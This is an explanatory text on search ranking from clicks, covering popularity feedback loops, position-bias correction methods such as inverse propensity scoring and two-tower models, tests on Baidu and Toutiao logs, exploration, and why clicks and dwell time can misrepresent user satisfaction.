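The example shows how clicks affect a ranking when nothing else does, but no large engine ranks by raw clicks alone. Engineers can adjust click counts for each result's position, show some results out of order to learn how good they are, or swap two results to check whether a lead is deserved. Other signals, such as the words on a page, can also break a tie or overturn a lead.

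### Popularity loops among people

Simulations can test whether a ranking rule creates winners when no item is better than the rest. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) simulated a social network whose users reacted to posts at random. When the system ranked posts by popularity, the correlation between early reactions and later visibility reached 0.98 by the tenth step, about a third of the way through a post's life. Since the reactions were random, the ranking rule alone must have produced the advantage. Choosing candidates from the accounts a user follows weakened the effect somewhat. Under collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on the behaviour of similar users, early reactions no longer predicted later visibility.

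Experiments with people show similar effects, and *Good Question!* (2026) describes two examples. In the Music Lab experiments of 2006, Salganik and colleagues let people see how popular songs were, and small differences in quality grew into very large differences in downloads. In 2013, Muchnik and colleagues found that a single positive vote on a social news site raised a post's final rating by 25%. In both cases, people could react directly to other people's opinions. Search engines normally show the order of the pages but not the click counts behind it, so these results may overstate the effect of rank alone.

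*Good Question!* reports an experiment on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers upvoted randomly chosen questions. An upvote encourages the person who asked, but it also changes how the site ranks the question, which may bring extra answers. The experiment is more realistic than a simulation, but its results are harder to interpret. Random assignment can show that an extra vote caused a change, but not how much of the change came from the ranking.

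Such a loop can also affect the livelihoods of the people whose items are ranked. *Beyond Exposure* (2026), a paper on fairness to these providers, therefore includes their income in its model of the loop.

### The dispute over the whole web

If lock-in were common, search engines might concentrate attention on pages that are already popular. Researchers argued about this in the 2000s, mostly by studying links rather than clicks. Google's original ranking relied heavily on PageRank, which scores a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it. This creates another feedback loop, because someone writing a new page may use a search engine to find something to link to, and each new link helps the page that was already at the top. *The Influence of Search Engines on Preferential Attachment* (Frieze et al.) calls this a "virtuous circle of limelight".

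Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity*, copied 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the links to 7.8 million pages that appeared in both copies. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start received more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received almost none. This shows that popular pages became more popular, but not that search engines caused it, since people who never use a search engine also find well-linked pages more easily.

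As they could not stop people from using search engines, Cho and Roy turned to a model. Let $P$ be the share of web users who like a page, and let $Q$ be the share who would like it if they saw it. The page gains admirers at the rate

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = c\,P^{k}\,(Q-P),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $k$ describes how strongly visits depend on popularity. If people only follow links, $k$ is 1, so a page with nine times the popularity gets nine times the visits. For people who only use a search engine, Cho and Roy combined two measurements. Clicks fell with rank to the power 3/2, and rank depended on PageRank to the power −3/2. Multiplying these exponents gives $k = 9/4$. A page that 90% of users like would then get about 140 times as many visits as one that 10% like.

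In the model, a page that everyone would like starts out liked by only one user in 100 million. With links alone, it becomes popular within 25 units of time. With search alone, it takes 1,650 units, 66 times as long, and nearly all of the rise comes at the end. The model therefore predicts a very long delay but no permanent lock-in, because a few visitors eventually find even the most obscure page.

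The factor of 66 depends heavily on that starting point. For a small starting popularity $P$, the waiting time under search is roughly proportional to $P^{-5/4}$. If the same page starts with one admirer in 10 million, Cho and Roy's equation gives about 93 units instead of 1,650, only about four times as long as with links alone. A brief mention on a popular site could therefore remove most of the delay.

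The model also assumes that everyone uses one search engine, which returns the same pages in the same order of popularity every time. Cho and Roy acknowledged that this was unrealistic for search in general, and suggested reading the model as a description of the pages returned for a single query, such as "XML".

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, compared this kind of model with traffic data. They got link counts for 28,164 sites from Yahoo and visit counts from Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many links should get ten times the traffic. Using their own measurements in Cho and Roy's search model, they expected about 63 times the traffic. The real figure was only about six times over much of the range, so popular sites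 had a smaller advantage than either model predicted.

Fortunato and his colleagues explain this by the variety of things people search for. Suppose a query matches one page in every thousand. The thousand most-linked pages on the web will typically include only one match, and it will come first in the results whether it has the most links of the thousand or the fewest. For a query this specific, all thousand pages have about the same chance of a click. The researchers simulated 4.5 million queries, using the range of result counts they found for 200,000 real queries from the search engine AltaVista. The simulated traffic matched the real pattern across four orders of magnitude.

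The match is impressive for such a simple model, but it does not settle the cause. The model assumes that a page's chance of matching a query is unrelated to its popularity. A large encyclopedia breaks this assumption because it has many links and covers very many subjects. The traffic data include visits from links, bookmarks and emails as well as searches, and Alexa's users may not have been typical. Fortunato and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that people may see less reason to link to a site that everyone can already find through search. The title of an earlier version of the paper, *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (2006), made a stronger claim than the published version, which says that search engines "partially mitigate" the advantage of popular sites.

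Cho and Roy may be right about a single query even if Fortunato and his colleagues are right about the web as a whole. A small site about harmoniums can get plenty of visitors from searches for harmonium repairs, while an excellent new introduction to XML stays on the second page of results for "XML". Varied queries give more sites a chance to come first for something, but they don't help a lower-ranked page overtake a higher-ranked one for the same query. Neither study tested this directly by tracking how individual pages ranked for the same query over time. Both also describe the web of about twenty years ago, and neither measured a search engine that learns from its own click log.

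### How a few pages can overtake many

*The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) shows that a small group of pages can rise from the bottom of a popularity ranking, past pages that started on top, and take more traffic than a large group would in its place. Suppose 3 of 20 news sites lean left and 17 lean right. Of 100 readers, 40 want a left-leaning site, 40 want a right-leaning one and 20 have no preference. If the 80 readers with a preference ignore rank, each left-leaning site gets about 13 clicks and each right-leaning site gets just over 2. An engine that ranks by clicks will then move the 3 left-leaning sites up, and the readers without a preference will click them because they are near the top.

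In the model, each reader chooses with a probability proportional to

$$\beta^{\,M-\text{rank}} \times \frac{\text{preference for the page's group}}{\text{number of pages in the group}},$$

where $M$ is the total number of pages and $\beta$ says how much more likely people are to click a page that is one place higher. When enough people have used the engine, a group with fewer than $M/(1+\beta)$ pages gets more total traffic than it would if it had more than $\beta M/(1+\beta)$ pages. With 20 pages and a $\beta$ of 1.22, this means that a group gets more traffic with 9 pages or fewer than with 11 or more.

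The proof requires that only a small share of readers have a preference. It also assumes that, before rank is considered, readers without a preference are as likely to choose from the 3 left-leaning sites as from the 17 right-leaning ones. Each of the 3 sites therefore has a large advantage even among these readers. If they picked a site at random instead, they would favour the larger group, and the smaller group would depend on its committed readers to rise in the rankings. In simulations where more readers had a preference, the effect persisted even when seven times as many preferred the larger group as the smaller one.

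Germano and Sobbrio found the same effect in an earlier model, *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines* (2018). As Germano and colleagues describe it, people in that model receive several pieces of information, and the ranking changes the probability that they reach a site but does not place the sites in a fixed list. The effect appears in both models, which suggests that it does not depend on the exact form of the ranking.

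Germano, Gómez and Le Mens then tested their model on 786 people recruited online. Each person saw a vertical list of 20 buttons leading to photos of cats or dogs, and chose one to rate. Only three or four fitted on the screen at once, and the dogs always started at the bottom. For some people the order stayed fixed, while for others it changed with every click. About 100 people took part in each version.

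| Dog photos out of 20 | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Share of clicks on dogs, ranked by clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 44% | 53% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 27% | 71% |

When the order was fixed, 3 dog photos attracted fewer clicks than 17, as expected. When clicks determined the order, the 3 photos attracted more clicks than the 17. Dog lovers made up about 55% of the people in both versions, so their numbers don't explain the reversal. The 8-photo version had a higher proportion of dog lovers, which may explain why dog photos received their largest share of clicks there.

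The dog photos escaped lock-in when there were only 3 of them because dog lovers were willing to scroll, and their clicks were concentrated enough to overcome the photos' low position. With 17 dog photos, the same demand gave each one far fewer clicks.

Each version of the experiment ran only once, which is a weakness because early clicks influenced later ones. The 101 people who saw 3 dog photos produced one ranking history, and another 101 might have produced a different one. Germano and his colleagues call the results a proof of concept. Simulations based on the participants' estimated preferences gave a similar pattern, with the dogs' share rising from 47% with 17 dog photos to 75% with 3.

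The effect helps users when only a few pages answer a question well, because those pages can rise quickly in the rankings. It can also help a hoax that only a few sites repeat, as with the deadly spider. Germano and colleagues warn that banning some unreliable news sites could increase the total traffic to such sites, because readers would concentrate on the ones that remain.

Which pages gain also depends on the behaviour that the engine rewards. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which people's actions continually changed a ranking of news items. One version used only clicks and showed everyone the same order. The other was personalised and gave heavy weight to highlights, a stronger form of engagement than a click. Compared with the first version, people using the second clicked about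 20% more on extreme items from their own political side, and centrist news received 15% to 20% fewer clicks. Because both versions were popularity loops, the difference measures only the effect of changing the loop. Earlier clicks also influenced later ones within each run, so statistical tests that treat clicks as independent may overstate the certainty of the result.

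## Correcting clicks for position, and where correction fails

In the two-page example, the better page B never overtakes page A, because people look at the first position twice as often as the second. If engineers know how often people look at each position, they can remove A's advantage by dividing each page's clicks by the rate for its position.

Dividing A's click rate by the chance that a user looks at rank 1 gives 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. For B at rank 2, the same calculation gives 0.27/0.45 = 0.6. These are the true relevances of the two pages, so an engine that ranks by the corrected figures puts B on top. B stays there, because the click rates become 54% for B and 18% for A, and division gives 0.6 and 0.4 again.

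### Weighting clicks

This correction is called inverse propensity scoring. A propensity is the chance that an observation gets into the data, which here is the examination probability. *A General Framework for Counterfactual Learning-to-Rank* (2018) traces the idea to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Horvitz and Thompson. If a survey reaches one farmer in ten and one city dweller in two, a statistician can count each farmer's answer ten times and each city dweller's answer twice. In the same way, a click at rank 2 in the example counts as 1/0.45 = 2.2 clicks, and a click at rank 1 as 1.1.

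Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used these weights to train ranking functions. Let $c$ be 1 if a user clicks page $d$ at rank $k$, and 0 otherwise. Under the position-based model, the expected value of the weighted click is

$$E\!\left[\frac{c}{e_k}\right] = \frac{P(\text{click})}{e_k} = \frac{e_k\, r_d}{e_k} = r_d.$$

The chance of a click is proportional to $e_k$, and engineers divide each click by $e_k$, so the two cancel. A single weighted click is still a poor guide, but the average depends only on the page. The proof requires $e_k$ to be above zero, because a page that nobody looks at gets no clicks, and weighting can't correct for that.

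The method doesn't need a reliable click rate for each page, so it also works for queries that people type only once. To score a ranking $S$, Joachims and his colleagues add up the ranks it gives to relevant pages, so a lower total is better. Nobody knows all the relevant pages, but a sum over the clicked ones has the same expected value:

$$\sum_{\text{clicked } d} \frac{\text{rank of } d \text{ in } S}{e_{k}},$$

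where $k$ is the rank at which the user saw the page. With A on top, 100 searches produce 36 clicks on A, which count as 40, and 27 clicks on B, which count as 60. Putting A first scores 40×1 + 60×2 = 160, and putting B first scores 60×1 + 40×2 = 140, so B should come first. With unweighted clicks, the totals are 90 and 99, and A would win.

Unclicked pages drop out of the sum, so engineers don't have to guess whether a user rejected a page or never saw it. For training, Joachims and colleagues add the weights to Ranking SVM, comparing each clicked page with every other candidate for the query and dividing any shortfall by the probability that the user examined the clicked page. As a result, reversing the ranking no longer satisfies every comparison, which it did in the 2002 version.

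The method also works when users sometimes click irrelevant pages. With enough data, the best ranking still scores highest, as long as users click relevant pages more often than irrelevant ones and make mistakes at the same rate in every position. Trust bias violates the last condition. If trust raises clicks on the top result by 20%, as in the earlier example, A's click rate is 43.2%, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.48 instead of 0.4. B still ranks above A with 0.6, but a better page with a relevance of 0.45 would stay below A. With the correction, a rival needs 1.2 times A's relevance to overtake it, down from 2.4 times. Joachims and his colleagues suggest extending the model so that the chance of clicking a page also depends on its position.

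### Wrong probabilities and rare clicks

The correction depends on accurate examination probabilities. Suppose engineers think that users look at rank 2 with a probability of 0.7 when the true figure is 0.45. B's estimate falls to 0.27/0.7 = 0.386, just below A's 0.4, so A stays on top. B overtakes A only if the engineers' figure for rank 2 is below 0.675.

An error in the other direction can be worse. Suppose B is the worse page, with a relevance of 0.3, and engineers think users look at rank 2 only 20% of the time. B's click rate at rank 2 is 13.5%, and dividing by 0.2 gives 0.675, so B moves above A. A is now at rank 2 with a click rate of 18%, which becomes 0.9 after the same division, so A moves back up. If engineers retrain on fresh clicks each time, the two pages keep swapping places, because whichever is lower looks better.

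In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small examination probabilities was tolerable, while underestimating them could do harm. Using raw clicks means assuming that people look at every position equally often, which is an extreme overestimate of the small probabilities. A rough correction that overestimates them less is therefore usually better than no correction.

Estimates from rarely seen positions are imprecise even when the probabilities are exactly right. Suppose B is at a rank that only 1% of users look at. In 1,000 searches it gets about 6 clicks, each counting as 100, so the estimate is 600/1,000 = 0.6, which is correct. But one click more or less moves the estimate by 0.1, and the typical error is about 0.24. At rank 1, the typical error after 1,000 searches would be under 0.02. The engine would need nearly 200 times as many searches to estimate B's relevance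 as precisely from the low rank.

Engineers often limit the weights by raising every examination probability below a chosen floor to that floor, which is called clipping. With a floor of 0.1, each click at the low rank counts as 10 instead of 100. The estimate becomes much steadier, but it settles around 0.06 instead of 0.6. Clipping therefore brings back part of the disadvantage that the correction was supposed to remove, especially for the pages most affected by it.

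This trade-off also appeared in the simulations, which used Yahoo search data with raters' grades and artificial clicks. With few clicks, ordinary Ranking SVM did better than the corrected version. As clicks increased, the ordinary version hardly improved, while the corrected one approached the quality of a model trained on all the grades.

Joachims and his colleagues then tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. They used about 7,200 clicks from 21 days to train one ranking function with the correction and one without it, and showed users merged lists of the results. The corrected function won on 95 queries and lost on 60, with 102 ties. It also beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking by 87 to 48, with 83 ties. Both results are statistically significant, but they come from one specialised engine whose users may not behave like people searching the web.

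### Estimating how often people look

An eye-tracking study of 29 students can't show how often a search engine's own users look at each rank, which varies with page design and device. The most direct way to measure this is to swap results at random. If the same result gets a click rate of 36% at rank 1 and 18% at rank 2, and only its position has changed, people look at rank 2 half as often as rank 1. Engineers need only this ratio, not the actual probabilities of looking, such as 0.9 and 0.45, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which ranking wins.

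Joachims and colleagues spent seven days swapping the top result with one at a random rank down to 21. The smallest examination probability they found, relative to rank 1, was about 0.12. They blended their noisy estimates with the overall click rate at each rank, which probably made the figures for lower ranks somewhat too small, since pages there also tend to be worse. For ranks below 21 they used the figure for rank 21, which is more likely to be too high. Swapping disrupts the results much less than shuffling the whole list, but many users still had to look further down for the engine's best result.

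Engineers can avoid the swaps by using differences between rankings that are already live. When a company tests two ranking systems on different groups of users, the same page often appears at different ranks, and the ratio of its click rates again gives the ratio of attention those ranks receive. This method, called intervention harvesting, doesn't require any further changes to users' results, but it works only if position is the only difference. Suppose the official marathon page is at rank 2 in January and at rank 1 in April. Its click rate rises partly because of the better position and partly because more people want the page in April. An engineer who attributes the whole rise to position will overestimate position bias and give too much weight to clicks on lower results.

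A third approach estimates attention and relevance together from ordinary logs. Regression-EM, for example, starts with a guess at both and uses it to interpret the results that nobody clicked. If B has an estimated relevance $r$ of 0.6 and users look at its rank with probability $e$ of 0.45, the chance that an unclicked B was relevant but unseen is

$$\frac{r(1-e)}{1-re} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.55}{1 - 0.27} \approx 0.45.$$

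The method counts the missing click as 0.45 of a relevant result, refits both models with such figures, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dual learning algorithm, which uses inverse weighting twice. The algorithm divides clicks by its current estimates of attention to learn relevance, and by its current estimates of relevance to learn attention. *Unbiased LambdaMART* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) added joint estimation to LambdaMART. It uses one set of weights for clicked results and another for unclicked ones, because LambdaMART learns from pairs that contain one of each. On artificial clicks, it closed about two thirds of the gap at rank 1 between a model trained on raw clicks and one trained on raters' grades.

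### Two towers that may be impossible to separate

Companies such as Airbnb and Yandex use a form of joint estimation called the two-tower model. One part of the model, the relevance tower, estimates how well a page fits the query. The other, the bias tower, estimates the effect of position and sometimes of other circumstances, such as the device. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse the usual version, which adds the two:

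$$P(\text{click}) = \sigma(\theta_k + \gamma_{q,d}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the effect of rank $k$, $\gamma_{q,d}$ is the relevance of page $d$ to query $q$, and $\sigma$ turns their sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 becomes 50%. Engineers train both towers to predict clicks. When the engine ranks results for users, it drops the bias tower and sorts by $\gamma$ alone.

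If A is always first and B always second, the towers have no unique solution. With $\theta_1$ set to 0, A's click rate of 36% gives $\gamma_A = -0.58$, and B's click rate of 27% requires $\theta_2 + \gamma_B = -0.99$. One solution is $\theta_2 = -1.15$ and $\gamma_B = 0.16$, which makes B the better page. Another is $\theta_2 = 0$ and $\gamma_B = -0.99$, which makes B worse and position irrelevant. Both predict every click rate in the log perfectly. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable, and no amount of data from the same fixed order can show which solution is right.

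Showing one page at both ranks removes the ambiguity, but not every page has to appear at every rank. If one page has been at ranks 1 and 2, and another at ranks 2 and 3, their click rates link all three ranks. The model is identifiable when such links connect every rank to the rest. Hager and colleagues take this result from earlier work by Chen and others and extend it to the two-tower model.

They also show that similar pages can replace swaps. The relevance tower usually scores a page from its features, such as how well its title matches the query. If two pages with nearly the same features appear at ranks 1 and 2, they should have nearly the same relevance, so a large difference in clicks must come from position. In simulations where the model matched the artificial users' behaviour, comparing similar pages was enough to recover the position effects from rankings that never changed.

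Similar pages become harder to find as engineers add features, because two pages that agree on ten measurements may differ on the next hundred. A deep neural network can also give very different scores to nearly identical pages, so that comparing them no longer works. Adding circumstances to the bias tower makes correction harder too, because five positions, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations, all of which need links.

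### When a good ranking produces bad training data

Earlier studies had found that two-tower models got worse as the live ranking got better. Each improvement to a search engine would then make its click data less useful for training the next model. Hager and colleagues found that the decline can happen, but only if the model's assumptions about how users behave are wrong.

Their argument starts from the logging policy, the ranking system that was live when the engine recorded the data. Let $\pi(d,k\mid q)$ be the chance that this system shows page $d$ at rank $k$ for query $q$, and let $\epsilon(q,d,k)$ be the difference between the true click probability and the model's prediction. When training ends, the errors for each page have to balance across positions:

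$$\sum_k \pi(d,k\mid q)\,\epsilon(q,d,k) = 0.$$

The errors at each position have to balance across pages in the same way. If the model can describe users perfectly, every $\epsilon$ is zero and $\pi$ has no influence, so it doesn't matter how often the engine showed each page in each position, provided there are enough links between positions. Otherwise, reducing some errors means increasing others, and $\pi$ determines which errors count most.

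Suppose the live system uses page dates to rank this year's marathon map at the top and an outdated one lower down, but the new model has no feature for dates. The model can't distinguish the two maps, so when the top one gets far more clicks, the best fit attributes the difference to position and overestimates position's effect. The outdated map then gets too much credit for each click it receives lower down. The better the live system sorts by date, the more consistently this happens.

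Hager and his colleagues tested this by hiding 36 of 136 features from the two-tower model, and separately by fitting a linear model to users whose preferences weren't linear. In both tests, the estimated position effects were less accurate when the live ranking varied less. The distortion was just as strong when the live system put the worst pages first. It comes from a consistent link between the model's errors and where pages appear, which can arise whether the ranking is good or bad.

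The earlier results were also partly an artefact of the simulation. To imitate an excellent search engine, researchers had sorted pages by raters' grades. The pages' features don't fully determine these grades, so the simulated rankings depended on information that the model didn't have. When Hager and his colleagues instead sorted pages by the scores of a neural network trained on the grades, most of the effect disappeared.

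Even the two-page example contains a slight mismatch. Its users follow the position-based model, which multiplies attention by relevance, while the two-tower model adds its terms inside $\sigma$. To match the click rates, that sum would have to fall by 0.94 for A and 1.15 for B when they move from rank 1 to rank 2, but the two-tower model applies the same drop to both. The best compromise is between 1.04 and 1.08, depending on how often the engine showed each order. The mismatch is harmless here, which suggests that engineers should worry more about missing information than about the exact shape of the formula.

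Their remedy is to weight every record, clicked or not, by $1/\pi(d,k\mid q)$. If A was on top in 95 searches out of 100 and B in 5, each record from the 5 counts 19 times as much as one from the 95, as though the engine had shown both orders equally often. Unlike inverse propensity scoring, which corrects for where users look, these weights correct for where the engine puts pages. In the simulations, the weighted estimates of position effects were the same however much the live ranking varied, though a small error remained because the model was still wrong. The weights didn't help when the ranking never varied, because there were no records from other positions to weight.

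Hager and his colleagues recommend fixing the model first and using the weights only if that fails. But the obvious fix, adding the missing features, makes similar pages rarer and the towers harder to separate.

### The test on Baidu's logs

Much of the evidence for correction comes from artificial clicks, which researchers often generate with the same position-based model that the correction assumes. Real logs with expert grades are scarce. In 2022 the Chinese search engine Baidu released a set with 1.2 billion search sessions and expert grades for about 7,000 queries. In tests published with the data, four correction methods did no better overall than a model trained on raw clicks.

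Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected problems with that comparison. Every model in it scored lower than a random ordering of the test pages. Its code used position effects copied from a software library instead of estimating them for Baidu. More than a fifth of the results in the logs were placeholders, such as a box of related searches. Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated the position effects in four ways and retuned all the methods. They trained their ranking models on about 1.8 million sessions, not the full 1.2 billion.

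All four estimates showed strong position bias on Baidu. Every correction method that predicts clicks did so better than the uncorrected model, but the rankings barely improved. The table gives their discounted cumulative gain for the top ten results, which is nDCG before dividing by the best possible total. Higher is better. All these models used features from a language model that Hager and his colleagues had trained.

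| How the model learns | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity scoring | Joint estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 | 7.66 (Regression-EM) |
| Whole lists | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.89 (dual learning) |
| Pairs of results | 8.23 | not tested | 8.22 (Unbiased LambdaMART's method) |

Learning from pairs of results instead of single results raised the score by about 0.7, while correcting for position raised it by at most 0.1 and sometimes lowered it. Correction had larger and less predictable effects when the researchers trained whole language models on the clicks. When these models learned from one result at a time, correcting with a two-tower model raised the score from 7.25 to 7.46, but inverse propensity scoring lowered it to 6.30, below the 6.69 of a random order. The best language model scored 8.48 and learned from whole lists without correction.

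BM25, a formula from the 1990s that mainly counts matching words, scored 9.54 and beat every model trained on clicks. Some of those models had the BM25 score as a feature and still did worse than the formula alone, which suggests a problem that has little to do with position.

One possible explanation is that the training pages differed from the test pages. The models learned from the ten results that Baidu had shown, but the raters graded pages from the top thousand candidates. Nearly all of the ten results probably match the query's words well, so word matching would do little to explain which ones people click. Among a thousand candidates, word matching may matter more than anything else. Only about 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data.

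Raters and users may also want different things. A user may be halfway through a series of searches, or want something that the query doesn't mention, while a rater sees only the query and the page. A model could then get better at predicting clicks without getting better by the raters' standard. Hager and colleagues list both explanations, along with more complicated user behaviour and the strength of Baidu's existing ranking, but can't tell from their data which is right. They doubt that the models were unidentifiable, because such different methods produced similar position effects.

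The correction has done better in a live test. Hu and his colleagues, most of whom worked at ByteDance, tried Unbiased LambdaMART in the search engine of the company's news app, Jinri Toutiao. They trained two rankers on 19.6 million search sessions, one with the correction and one on raw clicks, and compared them for 16 days. The share of sessions in which the first click went to the top result was a relative 2.64% higher with the correction. Assessors who compared the top five results for 100 queries preferred the corrected ranking for 21 and the uncorrected one for 11, and saw no difference for 68.

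Hu and colleagues' click result is solid, with about 1.5 million queries a day for each ranker. The assessors' verdict is weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The same method made no difference on Baidu's data. Both results could hold if correction mainly helps an engine predict what its own users will click among results they are likely to see. Toutiao's test measured almost exactly that, while Baidu's used raters' grades. But the results could also differ because Toutiao's engine searched news and Baidu's searched the whole web, or because Toutiao's test picked up benefits that grades miss.

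### Showing results out of order

Every correction described so far needs some variation in where pages appear. Exploration supplies it by showing some results out of their usual order to learn how good they are. Because the engine controls when this happens, engineers know how often each page appeared in each position and don't have to estimate it.

Theorists study this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines. A gambler sees only the payout of the machine they play, so they must decide how often to try machines that look worse. Hager and colleagues used a simple strategy called epsilon-greedy in their simulations, in which the engine shows a random order in a fixed share of searches and its best guess in the rest.

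If an engine that favours A ordered the two pages at random in 10% of searches, it would still show B on top in 5% of searches. After 2,000 searches, B would have been on top about 100 times, with a click rate there of about 54%, give or take 5 percentage points. A's click rate at the top is 36%. Both figures come from rank 1, so the engine can compare them without examination probabilities, and trust bias affects both pages alike.

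The usual measure of what users lose is regret, the average difference in usefulness between the best possible ranking and the one the engine showed. If usefulness means clicks, the locked-in order gets 63 clicks per 100 searches instead of 72, a loss of 9. Once the engine has learned that B is better, it still shows A on top in 5% of searches, which loses 0.45 clicks per 100 searches. Engineers can reduce that loss by making the engine explore less over time, but it will then take longer to test a good page that appears later.

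An example with only two pages understates the drawbacks of exploration. If an engine has 300 candidates for a query, a random order puts any given page on top one time in 300. If 10% of searches get a random order, that happens about once in 3,000 searches, and for a rare query it may never happen. Most of the people who get a random order also see mostly poor results.

A milder method is to randomize only one lower position and leave the rest of the list alone. If the engine draws the fifth result at random from 20 promising pages, each page appears there in 5% of searches, and users lose at most one good result. However, fewer people look at the fifth result than at the first, so the engine learns more slowly. If it compares clicks there with clicks at the top, it again needs to know how likely users are to examine each position.

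Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, propose leaving the exploration to users. Their engine always shows what it considers the best ranking. If it shows A, B, C, D and E, and a user clicks C and D, it concludes that this person would have preferred C, D, A, B, E. It then adjusts its weights immediately:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \Phi(\text{improved ranking}) - \Phi(\text{shown ranking}),$$

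where $\Phi$ turns a ranking into a row of numbers. If every user's choices achieve at least a fixed fraction of the possible improvement, average regret shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of searches. Halving it takes at most about four times as many searches, and the engine never has to show a result it believes to be worse.

That condition rules out much of the problem with position by assumption. A user can improve a ranking only by finding a better page further down, and in the two-page example, more than half the users never look at B. In the test of the method by Shivaswamy and Joachims, the simulated users went through up to 25 results and picked the best five, so they were far more thorough than the students at Cornell.

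## When clicks stop measuring what designers want

People click on a search result before they read the page, so they judge it by its title, web address and a line or two of preview text. Even when engineers correct perfectly for position, the relevance they estimate from clicks therefore measures only how attractive the link is. There was a hint of this problem in Baidu's logs, where the models that got better at predicting clicks hardly improved by the raters' standard.

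### What a click leaves out

Take two pages about road closures on marathon day. One has the headline "Every street you must avoid", and 60% of the people who see it click. Only 30% of them find what they wanted, because most of the page is about last year. The other is the city's official notice. Its title is dull and only 40% click, but 80% of those find what they need. If $a_d$ is the chance that someone who looks at page $d$ in the results clicks it, and $s_d$ is the chance that the page then satisfies them, then

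$$P(\text{satisfied click} \mid \text{looks at } d) = a_d \times s_d.$$

This is 18% for the headline page and 32% for the notice. Correcting for position recovers $a_d$, but a list of clicks contains no information about $s_d$.

In this example the correction even does harm. With the examination probabilities used earlier, 0.9 and 0.45, users click the notice in 36% of searches when it ranks first and the headline page in 27% when it ranks second. An engine that ranked by raw clicks would leave the notice on top. Ranking by corrected clicks would put the headline page first, and satisfied clicks would fall from about 37 to 31 per 100 searches.

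Some searches succeed without a click. In February 2011 the research firm Hitwise reported a "success rate" of 81.5% for Bing and 65.5% for Google, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Hitwise* (2011). Hitwise counted a search as successful if it led to a visit to a website. If someone typed "boston marathon start time", read the time on the results page and left, the search would have counted as a failure. The Next Web's *Google’s Matt Cutts responds to the Bing “success rate” claims* (2011) reports that Cutts, a Google engineer, disputed the measure. It's unclear from the figures how much of the gap came from answers on the results page, but an engine that answered more questions there would score worse. A ranking system that learns from clicks has the same problem, because a page whose preview already contains the answer gets no click for having supplied it.

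Clicks also don't show whether a reader found accurate information. A person who believed the hoax about the deadly spider clicked, read to the end and stopped searching, just like someone who had found an accurate article. Asking people whether they were satisfied wouldn't help, because they don't know that they were misled. Ratings of machine-written answers have the same weakness. A correct page with unwelcome news may even look worse in the log if people leave it and search for something more agreeable.

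### Reading time and quick returns

The engine usually can't see people reading another company's website, so engineers use the time people take to return to the results as evidence of satisfaction. Google's click signal historically used this measure.

A simple rule is to count a click only if the person stays away from the search results for at least 30 seconds. If everyone who is satisfied stays away that long and everyone else comes back sooner, 100 people who look at each page produce 18 long visits to the headline page and 32 to the city's notice, so the rule favors the notice. But satisfied people often come back quickly. A good page on the start time of the race answers the question in five seconds, while a page that puts the time below a history of the race may keep people for a minute. The rule then rewards the worse page and gives publishers a reason to put their answers further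 down the page.

Engineers can reduce this problem by comparing each visit with other visits for the same query. If people typically spend eight seconds on pages about the start time, a five-second visit needn't count against a page. But a gripping hoax or a page that hides the answer still looks better than its rivals, because people spend longer on it.

A person who never comes back to the results is harder to interpret. They may have found what they wanted, given up, or gone to make dinner, and the log looks the same in all three cases. If engineers count every missing return as a success, they reward pages that make people give up, but if they ignore these visits, they lose many successful ones. A quick return isn't always a bad sign, since someone comparing hotels may open five good pages and come back from each.

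Sometimes the log doesn't even record clicks correctly. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Microsoft experiment that ran some extra code whenever a user clicked a search result. The code slowed people down slightly, yet recorded clicks rose because fewer records were being lost. Many websites track clicks by having the browser send a small request to a server, and Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled that request when the user moved to a new page. In Safari, sites sometimes lost records of more than half their clicks. The delay gave the request more time to arrive. Engineers could recognise the problem because clicks didn't rise in Internet Explorer, which didn't cancel such requests.

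These losses can affect a ranking as well as an experiment. If a log misses half of Safari users' clicks, an engine that learns from it will treat many pages those users chose as pages they skipped. If they also prefer different pages from other people, the pages they prefer will fall in the ranking, and a browser update could reverse the effect overnight.

### Worse results and better numbers at Bing

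Kohavi and his colleagues at Microsoft also report that a fault in an experiment gave some Bing users very poor results. The number of distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of the top long-term goals of Microsoft's executives for Bing were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so by these measures the fault looked like a success.

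People searched more because they hadn't found what they wanted, and they clicked more advertisements because the ads had become more useful relative to the unpaid links. If searches rose by exactly 10% and revenue by exactly 30%, revenue per search rose by about 18%, so the extra searches alone can't explain the extra revenue. Kohavi and colleagues compare the result to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until customers leave.

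To find out what had gone wrong with the query count, they split it into three parts:

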